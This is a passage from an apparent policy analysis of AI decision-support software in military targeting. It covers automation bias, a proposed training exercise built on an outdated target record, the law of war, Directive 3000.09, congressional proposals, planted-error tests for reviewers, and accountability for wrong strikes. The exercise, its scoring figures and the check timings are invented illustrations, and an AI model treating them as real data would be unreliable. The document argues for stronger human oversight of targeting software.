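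Agencies could reserve some routine work for training. Suppose each junior analyst spends the first hour of every shift marking images without the software, then compares the results with answers that later evidence has confirmed. At 220 shifts a year, this would take 27.5 eight-hour days, well below the 45 days that Deloitte estimated AI could save an analyst. Software could also improve on the old apprenticeship by choosing images that target each learner's weaknesses and giving immediate feedback, which a busy senior colleague rarely can. But the agency would have to protect the training hour, because it would be the obvious thing to cut when the backlog grows.

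### An exercise with an outdated record

A unit doesn't need access to Maven to practise recognising when the software fails. The following exercise is an untested proposal. It needs teams of four, an instructor, printed files on 12 sites and about three hours. Ten of the sites are military. The other two used to be, and the machine's recommendations for them rely on the old records. The teams don't know how many files are out of date.

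One of those two files concerns a compound on a river. It was a naval depot in 2017 and is now a fish market. The team first gets a small, unclear picture taken 12 days ago and an intercepted call about unloading "the morning boats", which would fit either use. The machine's card reads "Naval depot, 0.94. Recommend strike." Four more items are available on request:

- the history of the database record, which shows that nobody has reviewed it since 2017
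- a larger copy of the recent picture, in which market stalls are visible
- a note in a separate database, where an analyst recorded the change of use in 2021
- the software's explanation of its recommendation, which is well written but cites only the old record and a picture from the same year

Each file takes ten minutes:

1. For four minutes, the team works without the machine. Each member privately writes down the chance that the site is military. The team then agrees on a figure and names one thing that would change its mind.
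2. The instructor hands over the machine's card. The team has four minutes to discuss it and may open two of the four extra items.
3. In the last two minutes, the team gives a new figure and either recommends the strike or refuses it. It writes down what it opened, how old that evidence was, whether it was independent of the machine's record, and why the team changed its mind or did not.

The instructor then reveals the answer. The first six files should be sound, so that the team gets used to a reliable machine. The seventh is the river compound, the first file with an outdated record. The eighth is sound again and tests whether the team has started rejecting good advice. The eleventh has the second outdated record.

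The instructor scores each team by taking its final probability that a site is military, subtracting 1 if the site is military or 0 if it is not, and squaring the result. A lower average across the sites is better. A team that follows the machine every time and always answers 90 per cent scores 0.01 on each of the ten military sites and 0.81 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.14. A team that distrusts everything and always answers 60 per cent averages 0.19. A team that answers 90 per cent for the military sites and 20 per cent for the other two averages 0.015.

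In the exercise, the team that always follows the machine scores higher than the one that always doubts it, even though following the machine led the first team to recommend striking a fish market. The instructor should therefore count wrong strikes and wrongly refused targets separately, in addition to keeping the overall score.

In the last 40 minutes or so, the teams read out their reasons for the seventh and eighth files. "The record dates from 2017 and the recent picture shows stalls" is a good reason. "The software was 94 per cent sure" is a bad one, and so is "we don't trust AI", even from a team that got the answer right. The private figures from the first step show whether someone had doubts and kept quiet.

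A unit could test whether the exercise works by randomly assigning half its teams to do it and giving the rest a lecture of the same length. Two months later, the instructors would add a few outdated records to an ordinary training queue without warning either group, then compare how many of those records each group caught and how many sound recommendations it rejected.

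## Rules and checks on the commander's reliance

An officer who has learned to doubt the software also needs time to check it. The law of war, the most widely binding of the rules, requires checking but sets no minimum time for it.

### The duty to verify a target

Customary law of war binds every state, whatever treaties it has signed. It requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify targets and reduce foreseeable harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military, as Brian Hudson notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

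"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The software might label the truck under the trees a launcher while a drone is overhead and could make a second pass in five minutes. An officer who approves the strike without that pass will find the decision hard to defend. If the truck is about to fire, approving the strike without a second pass may be lawful. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the first identification. A reliable label can be part of the evidence, but accepting it does not by itself fulfil the duty.

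The law is less clear when a force causes its own lack of time. A commander who decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves less time for each than one who spreads them over a week. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that non-governmental organisations worry the pace of AI-enabled operations may prevent forces from taking all feasible precautions. But lawyers usually judge feasibility from the position of the officer at the time, so it is hard to say when a pace set by superiors becomes a breach.

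### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It is an internal order that binds the US armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the directive aims to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow people to stop them. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

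The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. If Maven proposes a building as a target and an ordinary aircraft bombs it, the weapon is not autonomous, so the directive's reviews do not apply to Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such software because a person makes the final decision, even though the software has already shaped that decision.

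They seem to be right about the directive's scope. A House committee wants to add decision support to it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change." Decision support is still regulated without the addition, because the law of war applies to the strike and the intelligence directives on sourcing and AI apply to the analyst.

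A new version of the directive may already have replaced the January 2023 text. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The deadline fell on 3 September. Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

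### Two international texts

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration is not binding and sets no standard for the training, so a state could claim to comply after giving its officers very little.

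A draft negotiating text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 used similar wording, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Including "detect" goes further than the declaration, because a force can detect the bias only by measuring how its officers respond to wrong advice. But the draft is not binding, and governments have not agreed whether the talks should lead to a binding treaty. Even a treaty might not cover decision support, since the talks concern autonomous weapons.

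### What Congress has proposed

The main American proposals came before the September hearing, in the House and Senate versions of the annual defence act. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June 2026, would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to targets or recommend attacks. It would leave most of the details to the Pentagon.

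The Senate committee's version is more specific. According to Liang, it would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Just Security adds that personnel would have to train in questioning and overriding the software's outputs. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

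Both versions are vague about the reviewer's working conditions. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information or independence a person needs for review to work. It also finds that most of the proposals would record technical failures, but few would require reports of over-reliance. A staff that approved every recommendation without reading it would therefore generate no incident report as long as the software ran normally.

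The hearing took place on 16 September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but cannot amend or pass bills. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed decision support among the subjects. Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre took part. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing presented the concerns more fully than it tested responses to them.

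Several steps followed the hearing, though there is no evidence that it caused them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Pentagon moved ahead on autonomous weapons, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command. A new text of the defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The final wording may differ from what the committees approved in June, and the act will not become law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

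The previous year's defence act, already law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The framework may improve the models' advice, but it does not measure how officers use that advice.

Any of these rules would need people to enforce them. A congressional audit found that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

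### Faster adoption or tighter limits

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also causes deaths. If an enemy launcher stays in one place for only 20 minutes, a review that takes an hour will end too late for a strike, however accurate the software is, and the launcher may fire on a town. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater.

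The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, thinks the use of AI in planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that excessive controls could mean missed opportunities. He expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen promptly as the tools improve.

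Advocates of tighter limits reply that the person at the end of the process is the main safeguard against the software's errors, and that speed makes this safeguard weaker. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on more than a decade of work on the consequences of losing meaningful human control over force. Hudson argues that a person who sees only the final recommendation and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement.

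Dan Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a lawful strike on a real enemy commander may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. More accurate software would not remove this risk. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and he wants governments to redesign it and agree in advance which judgements people must make.

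The case for speed is much stronger for a launcher about to move than for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Delaying the strike on the school in Minab by a few hours would have made little military difference unless the building's supposed military use was urgent. A force could therefore set short reviews for moving targets and much longer ones for fixed sites. This would barely slow the strikes where speed matters most, though staffs would need to stop commanders from labelling every target urgent.

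### Checks a headquarters could use

A headquarters can adopt five practical checks without waiting for a new law. The times below are invented and assume a staff that reviews 100 recommendations a day and rejects 20.

| Check | Failure it addresses | Possible cost in time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where and when the staff may use the software | Use in conditions that testers did not cover | None per target, but manual work whenever the software is off | Errors within the permitted conditions |
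| A minimum record of what the approver examined | Approval without looking at the evidence | 2 minutes per target, or 3 hours 20 minutes a day | Evidence that the approver opened but misread |
| A second team with separate sources | Several people relying on the same bad evidence | 1 person-hour per target, or 100 a day for every target | Deception that fools both sets of sources |
| Expiry dates on data | Use of outdated records | 15 minutes per renewal | Recent evidence that someone misread |
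| A log of rejected recommendations | Gradual changes in the software or its reviewers | 10 seconds per rejection, or about 3 minutes a day | Wrong recommendations that reviewers approved |

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a staff may use decision support. Test results can guide those limits. Just Security reports that in early trials Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. A commander who knew this could have forbidden staff to rely on its tank labels in winter. Those figures are old, so the limits have to be based on current tests, and somebody has to switch the labels off when the weather changes.

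A useful approval record could be four lines long: what the officer opened, the date of the newest evidence, any evidence against approval, and the reason for approving. Software can fill in the first two lines automatically. The officer should write the other two before approving, because memory is unreliable afterwards. Officers can still fill in a mandatory form with copied phrases, so a supervisor would need to read a sample.

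A second team takes the most staff time of any check, but it can catch mistakes that rereading will not. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, according to Just Security. A second team could have started with other sources, such as the man's employer or the history of the address, and given its view before learning the first team's. If the staff reserved this check for the ten targets closest to civilians, it would take 10 person-hours a day instead of 100.

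Expiry dates are less of a burden because analysts can do most of the work before a war. If a force keeps records on 10,000 fixed sites and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one every six months, the reviews take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. A truck's location might expire in minutes and a factory's function in months. An expired record should block a strike until someone renews it with new evidence, rather than only trigger a warning, which people can ignore. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, although the Pentagon has not published its findings. A commander may need to override the block in an emergency, but should have to sign for it and give a reason.

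A log of rejections would show commanders and outsiders how many recommendations are rejected, a figure they now lack, though it would not prevent a bad strike on the day. It should distinguish between "wrong object", "old evidence", "too much risk to civilians" and "no aircraft available", because only the first two count against the recommendation's accuracy. Analysts would later have to check a sample of both rejected and approved targets. If superiors used the log to single out officers who rejected too many recommendations, those officers would soon start approving more of them.

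Hudson proposes a stronger check, in which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when their reliability or legality is in doubt. Suspension would stop a fault from recurring while investigators look for it. But it could slow a force during a battle, and staff working by hand might make more mistakes than the software did. Suspending only one function, such as generating targets from old database entries, would reduce both risks.

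### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these checks measures how well reviewers catch mistakes. Exercise organisers can measure this by planting recommendations they know to be wrong. Airport security services do the same when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage.

Suppose the organisers mix 50 false recommendations with 450 sound ones, and the reviewers catch 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 80 per cent, but because the 50 cases are only a sample of the errors the reviewers might face, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent (the 95 per cent interval). If the software later made 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, reviewers with an 80 per cent catch rate would miss about four, but the interval allows for anywhere from two to seven. If the reviewers caught 160 of 200 false recommendations, the interval would narrow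 to about 74 to 85 per cent.

The organisers also have to count how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject. Suppose a second team takes the same test:

| Result | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| False recommendations caught, out of 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 450 | 27 (6%) | 180 (40%) |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 5 |
| Right targets approved | 423 | 270 |

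Team B has the better catch rate, but it stopped only five more false recommendations while rejecting 153 more sound ones, or about 31 for each extra catch. This may be the right choice if a wrong strike would hit a crowded street and the right targets can wait, but it would be a poor one if those targets were launchers firing at a city. A commander who saw only the catch rates would conclude that other teams should copy Team B. Yet the difference between 40 and 45 catches could easily be due to chance, while the difference in false rejections could not.

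An overall score can also hide a specific weakness. If 25 of the planted errors were misread images and 25 were outdated records, Team A might have caught 24 of the first kind and only 16 of the second. Its catch rate for outdated records would be 64 per cent, with an interval of about 45 to 80 per cent. Putting expiry dates on records would help this team more than practice at reading images.

The test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they know they are in an exercise and errors are common enough to keep them alert. A more realistic test would plant one error per hundred recommendations in a training queue over several months. At 100 recommendations a day, collecting results on 50 errors would take 50 working days. The organisers should keep planted errors out of live target lists, where a missed one could lead to a real strike.

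CSET recommends that people who operate decision support in lethal operations hold formal qualifications and that their units be certified regularly. Qualification and certification could both include a planted-error test. CSET also recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer who records incidents, and that officer could keep the test results.

### Who answers for the decision

Suppose a strike destroys a clinic that the software listed as an arms depot. The developer did not display the record's age because it expected analysts to check. The analyst assumed that the software would flag an old record, and the commander assumed that the analyst had checked the date. Nobody had checked it, though each of them can call their own reliance reasonable.

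Just Security notes that states and commanders remain legally responsible when they use AI, as do individuals under criminal law where the law provides for it. The state is responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces, no matter who made the mistake. The commander had a duty to do what was feasible to verify the target. If the date was one click away, failing to ask for it is hard to excuse. If nobody could have found the date in time, the commander may have met the duty, and more of the fault lies with whoever accepted software that did not show it.

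Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require more than an honest mistake. A state may therefore be responsible for the harm to the clinic even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The analyst can still face discipline for breaking professional standards. The developer is outside the chain of command and is accountable mainly through its contract, so the Pentagon can hold it responsible for a missing date only if the contract required one.

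Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate or recommend targets. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would similarly require a designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Naming one person makes it harder for people to assume that somebody else has checked. But if superiors give that person 72 seconds per target, the blame falls on someone who could not have prevented the error. NSPM-11 does not solve this problem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026)'s summary, its accountability section makes commanders personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance, but does not mention wrong targets.

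A fairer arrangement would hold people responsible for what they could control. The developer would be responsible for the error rates it reports and for showing the age of its data, the database's owner for keeping the record current, and the analyst for the identification and for passing on any doubts. The commander would be responsible for the decision to strike, and whoever set the pace for the time available to check. This works only if the force records what each person saw and when. Otherwise investigators will probably blame the officer who signed the approval, because they can prove only the signature.
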